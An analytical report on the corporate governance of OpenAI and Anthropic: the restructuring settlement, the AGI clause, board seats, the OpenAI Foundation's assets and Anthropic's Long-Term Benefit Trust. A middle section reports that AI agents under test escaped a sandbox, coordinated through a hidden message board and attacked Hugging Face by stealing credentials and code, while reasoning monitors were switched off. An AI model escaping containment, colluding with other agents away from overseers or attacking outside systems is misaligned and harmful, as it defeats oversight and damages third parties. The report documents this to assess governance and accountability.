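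Other omissions favour the new terms. The Foundation can sell shares long before OpenAI makes large profits, whereas the old claim would have paid last. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. *V* may also differ between the columns, because OpenAI maintained that investors would not supply enough money under the caps. The economist Luigi Zingales disagreed, arguing that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. His argument is good for the first investors but less convincing for later ones, whose caps were much lower.

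California agreed not to object on the basis that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, but the memorandum contains no valuation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair price was more than half the company, and called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. His estimate included a premium of 20% to 40% of the company for control. The Foundation kept much of that control, which weakens this part of the argument. The stronger complaint is that the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns.

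The new stake also gives the Foundation a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant's deadline could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases. The committee's members do not personally own the Foundation's shares, and the mission-only duty bars them from considering stockholders' gains. But they could still reason that a richer Foundation would cure more diseases, and that increasing its wealth therefore serves the mission.

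### How the AGI clause ended

Under the old AGI clause, as OpenAI described it publicly, the nonprofit's board could keep AGI from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI had reached it. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. In practice, the board may have had less freedom. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that the companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as OpenAI systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That is close to the combined profit ceilings of Microsoft and the first-round investors, so under this definition Microsoft would have lost its rights only when OpenAI could pay it nearly everything it was owed.

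The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the remaining effect of declaring AGI. OpenAI could still make the declaration, but the agreement required a panel of independent experts to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own or with other partners.

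In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they amended their agreement. The amendment made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive immediately but kept its 2032 end date (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They are clearly right about the models and the payments. But the announcement did not mention research methods, so a verified declaration of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to those a little early.

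The Foundation lost a power that its directors would have struggled to use. But Not For Private Gain notes that under the old exclusion, OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Microsoft could not have objected, whereas it now has rights to such a system until 2032. If the safety committee stopped OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, the published terms do not make clear whether Microsoft would also have to hold it back. The "safety guardrails" may cover this, but the companies have not described them.

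### Verdicts on the settlement

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that his office had secured concessions to ensure charitable assets served their purpose. Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", and acknowledged that the changes the two offices prompted had made OpenAI better.

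Most critics accepted that the outcome was better than the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain called it "a substantial improvement", though still contrary to the charitable mission. Obsolete described modest gains in governance and an enormous financial loss. The Foundation still gave up a great deal compared with the structure OpenAI had until October 2025. It had managed the whole business with the mission ahead of profit in every decision, whereas the mission now comes first only in decisions about safety and security.

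Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is some evidence that it tried. The attempt failed, which supports Weissman's broader point, but the directors at that time had no contract obliging the company to give them staff and information, and attorneys general were not meeting the company every quarter.

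Obsolete also argued that the attorneys general had made a political choice. The legal experts it consulted thought OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance the mission. Instead, two elected officials were dealing with one of the country's most important companies, whose executives had reportedly discussed leaving California. The memorandum provides some support for this argument. It opens with praise for OpenAI's thousands of jobs and billion-dollar contribution to the state's economy, and the first commitment it lists is to keep the company's headquarters in California.

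Each office had only to decide not to oppose the restructuring, without finding that it was good for humanity. In Delaware, under *Oberly v. Kirby*, that decision counts as approval on the beneficiaries' behalf. California's memorandum expressly reserves all the attorney general's rights, which leaves some room to reopen the matter if OpenAI's information proves false or the company breaks its promises.

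## November 2025 to December 2026: how OpenAI's nonprofit control has worked

About ten months into the new structure, Not For Private Gain (2026) graded OpenAI on 20 of its commitments to the attorneys general. The review's five signatories work for two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They were not neutral, since their campaign had opposed OpenAI's original plan. They also had to judge from outside, because OpenAI has published few of the documents that would show whether it kept its commitments.

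| Grade | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the Class N powers; the same mission for both bodies; publishing the Charter; the safety committee's power to require precautions |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the Foundation's vetoes; the safety committee's approval right; its chair's access to meetings; talks with the attorneys general; advance notice; training |
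| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest rules and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only duty; staff and resources for the Foundation; an independent majority on OpenAI Group's board |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the annual public report |

Most of the five passes concern things anyone can check, such as an address or a web page. "Presumed compliant" means only that the reviewers had seen no sign of a breach. They gave that grade to OpenAI's regular talks with the attorneys general, for example, although nothing about those talks is public.

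The three worst grades are for commitments that strongly affect the Foundation's practical authority, but there is little evidence on whether OpenAI Group's directors have kept their duty to consider only the mission. The reviewers doubt that they have, because the company had several safety failures in 2026. However, directors who consider only the mission can still make bad safety decisions, and only records or testimony could show that they had weighed investors' financial interests.

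### Musk's trial

Elon Musk's lawsuit, which produced some testimony in May 2026, centered on the claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. He said he had given his $38 million to a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone, not to a business that would enrich its leaders and Microsoft. In January his lawyers had estimated the "wrongful gains" of OpenAI and Microsoft at $79 billion to $134 billion. He lost because he had sued too late. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not stop them from making the same argument.

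On 12 May Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that many other times its questions had held up a release while the company gathered more data. These are the only publicly documented cases of the committee slowing OpenAI down, and Not For Private Gain found no details of when or why they happened. The committee is older than the restructuring, so one or both requests may date from before the agreements. Nobody has documented the committee refusing a release outright.

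Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback. This could mean that management accepts its authority, or equally that the committee has so far asked only for delays that mattered little to the company or that managers already thought sensible. A custodian body shows its practical authority when it insists on something the company badly wants to avoid, and the testimony contains no such case.

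Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified the same day. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the public benefit corporation as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This accurately described where the researchers work. But the agreements give a committee of the Foundation final authority on safety, and Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the chairman of both boards had left that role out.

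### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

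OpenAI's employees had several chances to prevent it, according to the sequence that Not For Private Gain assembled from OpenAI's reports and the press:

- From 12 May, agents left messages for one another on an improvised message board. A team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
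- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- During the tests, OpenAI did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.
- OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible about a week after the attack, when Hugging Face had already made it public.

These were all decisions about safety and security in the ordinary sense. But the agreements are clearest about the committee's power to stop releases, and OpenAI had not released these models. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, which gives the directors a say in what lessons OpenAI draws but does not reveal what the directors knew beforehand.

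Even a well-informed committee would have struggled to keep up. Staff patched the server and restarted the tests in three days, over an American holiday weekend in July, and part-time directors are unlikely to review a decision made that quickly unless staff are required to wait for them. The committee could have set a rule in advance, such as that no hacking test may resume after an escape without its approval. A power to halt releases cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it.

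Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, though the reviewers considered OpenAI's incident the most serious. A contractor's mistake had left the Anthropic and Meta models connected to the internet, while OpenAI's found and exploited unknown flaws in the company's defences.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had let the restructuring proceed on the understanding that "safety will be prioritized", in the words of his *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). After the attack, he sued OpenAI Group and the Foundation in the Superior Court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, while assuring the public that it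 tested them under strict control. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which apply to any business. These laws let him seek civil penalties and an order to remove the danger, whereas the memorandum that OpenAI signed in 2025 sets no fines. He also doesn't have to prove what the directors were thinking, as he would if he accused them of breaking the mission-only duty.

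Bonta sued the Foundation along with the company, treating the custodian as partly responsible for what it controls. That should encourage the Foundation's directors to supervise more closely. The suit is also slightly awkward, because any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets that his office is supposed to protect.

The case followed a wider investigation of OpenAI, which his office had confirmed by July in response to a public records request. Florida's attorney general had sued the company and Sam Altman in June over alleged deception and harm to Floridians. Florida is not a party to the restructuring agreements, and its lawsuit shows that OpenAI has to answer to officials who never negotiated with it.

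### The release of Astra

Another decision, about the model Astra, was much closer to the safety committee's usual work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classes it as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

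In August, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on the 28th. The pause is good evidence that safety concerns can slow the company down. OpenAI announced it as its own decision, and whether the Foundation played any part is unknown.

The pause also exposed a gap in OpenAI's rules. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, had promised safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, and it did not mention that the company now had two boards or that the safety committee could stop a release. When OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, it already suspected that Astra was Critical. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards.

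OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than two months after disclosing the attack. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the safety committee has the final say on such releases and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. So the committee presumably approved the release, or at least chose not to stop it. The new safeguards may have justified that choice, but without the committee's reasons, outsiders cannot tell how carefully it reviewed the release.

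The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had also failed to publish promised risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. The group thought this might break California's AI safety law, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The law, SB 53, fines large developers up to $1 million for each breach of their own published safety rules. OpenAI had disputed a similar accusation from a watchdog in February, over an earlier model.

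A developer can reduce its exposure to such a law by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It omits the older policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. It also applies largely to models in use outside the company, so it would hardly have applied to the tests that led to the July attack. The mission-only duty and the committee's approval right go further than the framework on paper, so it is even more important to know how OpenAI interprets them. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

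### Nine directors with two seats

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bankers to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American custody bank BNY. This was a sign that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, in the view of Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its own board and to the safety committee. Larry Summers, who had joined in the 2023 settlement, was no longer a director. The Foundation's 11 directors were now:

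- on both boards: Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince;
- on the Foundation's board alone: Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who attend OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote.

Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline, and within days of the review that had criticized the empty seat. OpenAI chose the least disruptive way to meet the requirement. It had originally said that an existing Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on that board, which would have meant giving up a vote at OpenAI Group. Recruiting an outsider instead allowed the nine directors who sat on both boards to keep both seats. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year, called this "the bare minimum".

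The overlap between the boards is therefore almost as large as before, and many of the nine also have business reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of them:

| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer |
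| Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The board itself decides which ties compromise a director's independence, and it does not count all of these. If it did, only three of OpenAI Group's nine directors would be independent, short of the majority that the agreements require. Some ties are also weaker than others. A bank that buys software from OpenAI could buy it elsewhere, and its chief executive might prefer a cautious supplier. Altman's and Ogunlesi's interests are more worrying because a decision to slow down would reduce spending on AI infrastructure and suppliers.

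Christiano's seat on the board is the strongest evidence that the Foundation takes oversight seriously. He led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and helped develop the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback. He has also evaluated advanced models for the US government. He knows enough to question the company's researchers on technical matters.

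Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, though he warned that these were rough personal beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion", and said that joining did not mean he endorsed the company's practices.

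Having one expert does not give the committee a staff. Christiano keeps an advisory post in government, where he will stay out of matters concerning OpenAI, so he too is a part-time overseer. Inside Philanthropy reports that Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, also serves on the committee, but he has a seat on OpenAI Group's board as well. In September the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any employee dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation can request such employees from OpenAI Group, so the most likely explanation is that it has not asked for any.

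Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The first annual report on the mission would have been a good place to start. The reviewers had suggested that the report explain how often the committee used its powers, what staff it had, and when it learned of the escapes. OpenAI Group does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring closed.

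### The Foundation's money

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its tax filing for the year values its interest in OpenAI Group at about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The New York Times obtained the filing, which is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

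Its spending is tiny by comparison, although it is growing fast.

| | Amount | Share of assets at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025, to more than 200 organisations | $41 million | 0.02% |
| Spending planned for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Grants approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| What a 5% payout would come to | $8.4 billion | 5% |
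| Pledge of October 2025 | $25 billion | 15% |

The figures for late 2026 come from *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, which also reports that the Foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars of the approved sum. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to fulfil its pledge.

The 2026 figures are a better guide than the 2025 figure, because the Foundation received its shares only in the last weeks of October 2025. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as one, so the rule does not apply to it. Another reason Not For Private Gain found the slow start strange is that Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If the Foundation's leaders believe that, money for making society more resilient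 to AI is worth far more now than in the 2040s.

The Foundation has respectable reasons to give its money away slowly. Nearly all its wealth is in shares of a private company, which are harder to sell than listed stock. It also made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and a new organisation that tried to give away $8 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of it. The reviewers said it has recruited well since then, and praised its choice of the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on AI resilience and of Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science funder, to lead its work on disease.

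They were more concerned that the company might use the charity's money for its own purposes. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their part with company money. OpenAI has also suggested that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but it has not specified whose shares it would hand over. If all the shares came from the Foundation, it would lose more than a fifth of its holding while OpenAI's other investors lost nothing.

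The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI is already shrinking. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that bought new shares, earlier holders kept 730/852 of the company, and the Foundation's 26% became about 22.3%. That stake was worth about $190 billion, more than before, but carried a smaller share of the votes. If each share carries one vote, investors who want to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would now need about 86% of the other shares, down from 90%.

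### The planned listing

OpenAI confidentially filed its first paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026. A confidential filing lets the federal Securities and Exchange Commission comment on a company's disclosures before investors see them. In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

A coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, unions and philanthropic groups called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's planned listing. Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), argued in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks its structure poses to investors. They feared that OpenAI would instead have to disclose less, because the SEC had proposed looser disclosure requirements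 for companies with higher valuations, and OpenAI's valuation could reach $1 trillion.

Aguilar and Bracy mainly argue that buyers may not realise that a charity controls the company. They are right that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint directors, because that power comes from its Class N stock. But it would lose the ordinary votes with which it can protect directors from removal. Aguilar and Bracy also overstate the nonprofit's position by crediting it with sole authority over safety and security decisions. OpenAI Group's directors make most of those decisions, under the mission-only duty, and the safety committee can overrule them.

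Fuller disclosure would probably help the Foundation in court. Investors who bought shares after reading that the company may hold back a profitable model for safety's sake could hardly claim that it had misled them. But the $2 million threshold for listed companies will make it much easier for them to sue in general. The mission-only duty gives the directors a good defence on safety and security decisions, so shareholders would have reason to dispute which decisions count as such.

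Disclosure could also increase the pressure to loosen the agreements. If investors pay less for shares in a company that a charity controls, every shareholder would gain from weakening that control, including employees with stock and the Foundation itself, whose grants depend on the share price. A listing would also make the financial cost of delaying a model more visible. Nobody knows that cost exactly today, but if the shares of a listed company fell after the board delayed a model, staff who remember November 2023 would know how much their own holdings had lost.

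Investors cannot rewrite the terms alone, because the main changes need the Foundation's approval. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing, and to publish any approval the Foundation gives in the process. The nine directors who sit on both boards would both request that approval and decide whether to give it.

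## 2021 to October 2026: Anthropic's trust from design to board majority

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research and wrote most of its Charter, according to Time. The founders set up Anthropic in 2021 as a company with investors and voting shares, rather than putting a charity in charge, and planned for a separate body that would gradually gain the power to choose most of the directors. By April 2026 that body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had apparently chosen four of the seven directors, but a resignation ended its majority about five weeks later.

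### Why the founders wanted more than a PBC

Anthropic explained the Trust in 2023 with an argument about externalities, the good or bad effects a deal has on people who take no part in it. The general public cannot bargain with a company the way its customers, workers and suppliers can. Stockholders elect directors, can remove or sue them, and often pay them in shares, which gives directors strong reasons to put stockholders first. Anthropic expected this arrangement to serve outsiders less well as the effects on them grew, and it thought AI's effects might be larger than any before.

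Becoming a PBC solved only part of the problem. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that the form gave directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". Longer testing makes safety researchers more confident in a model, but it can reduce earnings by shortening the time the company has the best model on the market. If investors elected every director, they could vote out those who chose longer testing. The founders wanted someone other than investors to choose most of the directors.

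Anthropic also changed the public benefit that its directors must weigh. According to Willison (2026), its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". Almost any useful product improves humanity technologically, so the reference to long-term benefit gives directors a somewhat better reason to turn down a short-term gain.

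Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in everyday business. They might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to be first to market. Anthropic maintained that profit and public benefit align for most decisions, because safety research requires advanced models, which require revenue. If that is right, the Trust could do very little for years and still be working as intended, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was effective.

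### The 2023 design

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan in the meantime. When Anthropic closed its third large round, Series C, in May 2023, it amended its charter to create the Class T stock that the Trust holds. It also gave the Series C and later investors a board seat of their own.

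The Trust has the same purpose as the company. As Morley and colleagues explain, the trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. The directors of OpenAI's Foundation have no duty to balance the mission against profit. An Anthropic trustee who wanted to stop all commercial releases for safety reasons would arguably depart from the Trust's purpose.

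The Trust has five voting trustees and an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust company whose narrow role is meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their successors since then. Before each election, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they need not follow them.

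Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. That makes it easy to replace a trustee who has stopped paying attention, but it could also make it easy to drop one who keeps objecting to what the company does. Management would then give its opinion on the replacement.

Trustees may not own equity in Anthropic or share in its profits, and receive pay only for their time and service. Even a tiny stake would be a large temptation, since 0.001% of the company would have been worth nearly $10 million at the $965 billion valuation from its May 2026 funding round (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*).

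The Trust's power over the board grew from one of the five directors to two and then three. The last step depended on a "Final Phase-In Date". According to the certificate, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, this was the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The date fell in November 2024, so the board must have made that finding in about March. Fundraising therefore gave the Trust the right to a majority two and a half years before the final deadline. Tying the Trust's power to fundraising was sensible, because a company with billions of dollars from investors is under more pressure from them and can do more harm.

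Class T stock also entitles the Trust to notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares changes hands, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). For the shares, the notice period is only five calendar days. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, which can veto a sale of OpenAI Group, the trustees cannot veto such a deal. They would have to get their directors to stop it, or replace those directors, within the five days.

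They can also ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid costs that clearly exceed the benefit. This right resembles the OpenAI Foundation's right to staff and research, except that the Foundation's own board settles any dispute about what is reasonable. Morley and colleagues do not say who settles such disputes at Anthropic.

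### The 2024 dispute over the Trust's power

Anthropic announced that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but did not disclose how large those supermajorities had to be. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman focused on this in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, arguing that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Stein-Perlman added that stockholders might never have to use the override, because trustees might avoid provoking them for fear of losing their powers.

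Stein-Perlman also objected that the trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers, was not public, and that Anthropic had not announced whether the Trust had elected the director it was due to elect in autumn 2023. Stein-Perlman could think of no good reason to hide something as simple as a voting percentage, and suspected that the details would look bad. Stein-Perlman did not argue for giving the trustees unlimited power, and accepted that someone might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or abused its position.

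That concession resembles the designers' argument for an override. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and thought it rare to get such a structure right on the first try. If nobody could overrule trustees who choose their own successors, a badly drafted rule or a trustee who had lost all judgement could do lasting damage. The supermajority needed for an override would grow over time, as the company learned from experience and its technology became more powerful.

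The weakness in this reasoning is that it relies on stockholders to correct the trustees. Stockholders have a strong motive to act if overly cautious trustees cost them money, but most would have no financial reason to complain if the trustees were too lenient with a profitable but reckless company.

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the voting thresholds for changing the Trust's rights in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change either in a single vote or by winning three separate votes. Both routes became harder one year after the Final Phase-In Date.

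| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single vote:** all voting stock except the Trust's | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate votes:** founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

The increase from 75% to 85% was already in the 2024 certificate and needed no further vote. The certificate also required at least 75% of the directors to approve such an amendment. On a board of five, that means four directors, so if the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to vote to weaken the Trust. On a board of seven with four Trust appointees, at least three of those four would have had to do so.

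The founders' votes mattered most in any attempt to overrule the Trust. From November 2025, holders of just over a quarter of the founders' shares could defeat the separate votes. Investors could then try the single vote, but the founders could block that too if they had more than 15% of the votes between them. Outside investors would therefore have found it hard to overrule the Trust against the founders' wishes. The trustees had much less protection if the founders, who run the company that the Trust is supposed to check, agreed with the main investors.

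Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion by 2024, but Israel told Time that neither owned voting shares. A person familiar with the matter put each company's stake below 15%. Denying them votes removed an obvious danger, because both have large AI businesses of their own. But non-voting stock also reduces the share of the company needed to reach the voting thresholds. If a third of Anthropic's stock carried no votes, the owners of about 57% of the company could cast 85% of the votes.

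It was not even clear that the certificate allowed an override. Stein-Perlman found another clause that seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening the Trust while the Trust held Class T stock, and could not reconcile the two. In October 2026 loops read the latest version of the certificate and found no way for other shareholders to overrule the Trust. Converting the Class T share to ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which stayed secret until Anthropic's listing in November 2026. Morley and colleagues had written that all the governing documents used the same amendment procedures, so the certificate's thresholds were the best available guide to those in the trust agreement.

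Stein-Perlman later softened some of the criticism in comments on the post. One worry had been that the company and large stockholders could "enforce" the Trust against the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic said this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though Stein-Perlman had not verified this. After studying who held which shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable", but still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement or at least let a trusted outsider read it.

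Other contracts also stayed private. Loops pointed to a voting agreement that the Trust appears to have signed, which might commit it to appoint directors in certain ways. An earlier certificate required either the preferred investors' director or 61% of the board to approve matters listed in an investors' rights agreement. Three Trust appointees on a board of five would have made up 60%, just short of that threshold. The rule's importance depended on which matters were listed, and outsiders could not see the list. The September 2026 certificate no longer contained the rule.

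### Whether Anthropic's directors could dismiss the chief executive

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, partly because directors elected by the Trust, like any other directors, owe duties to stockholders, whereas OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for investors. Time concluded that the Trust's influence would be limited, because its directors would face similar incentives to the rest of the board.

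Israel's answer was probably too confident as a matter of law. PBC law gives directors enough freedom that a board majority would have a good defence if it dismissed the chief executive after careful discussion because it thought he was neglecting the mission, even if the company lost value. Time's conclusion also conflates duties with incentives. All the directors owe the same duties, but a director whom the trustees can remove has an additional reason to listen to them.

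In practice, OpenAI's directors lost to employees who threatened to leave and a partner ready to hire them. Anthropic's employees also own stock, and many are presumably loyal to Amodei as a founder. Anthropic's reassurances may have made a similar dismissal harder for the Trust, because an investor who had heard from the company's top lawyer that it was impossible would probably resist it.

Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, described a different problem to Time. Anthropic believes it has to stay at the frontier to do good safety research, so Colson expected its directors to feel obliged to accept a large technology company's terms if the money ran out. The power to elect directors is little help if every candidate would have to take the same deal. MPower Financing's directors later faced a smaller version of the choice Colson described.

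### How the Trust filled its seats

| Director | Joined | Background | Trust appointees among sitting directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Chief executive of the data company Confluent | 1 of 4 |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | 2 of 5 |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | 3 of 6 |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 4 of 7 |

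Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the Trust's appointees a majority, which on a board of seven means at least four. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, but loops concludes by elimination that he was the fourth appointee. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors elected.

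The trustees used their powers late. They were due to elect a first director in autumn 2023 but did not announce Kreps until the following May. They could elect a second from July 2024, and Hastings joined ten months later. They gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024 and took about 17 months to use it. Anthropic had publicly committed only to a trustee-elected majority within four years, by May 2027, and it met that deadline a year early.

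There may be good reasons for some of the delay. Few people have the experience and time to oversee a company like Anthropic and no conflicting interests, and a bad appointment could be worse than an empty seat. The Trust was also short of trustees for over a year. But the company changed a great deal in the meantime. It rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026, when directors elected by the Trust held at most half the board seats.

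The majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps stepped down in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive has an extra vote to break ties. Amodei could therefore have settled any dispute between the two groups in management's favour, except where he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. The trustees still had the formal authority to restore their majority but did not use it during those months.

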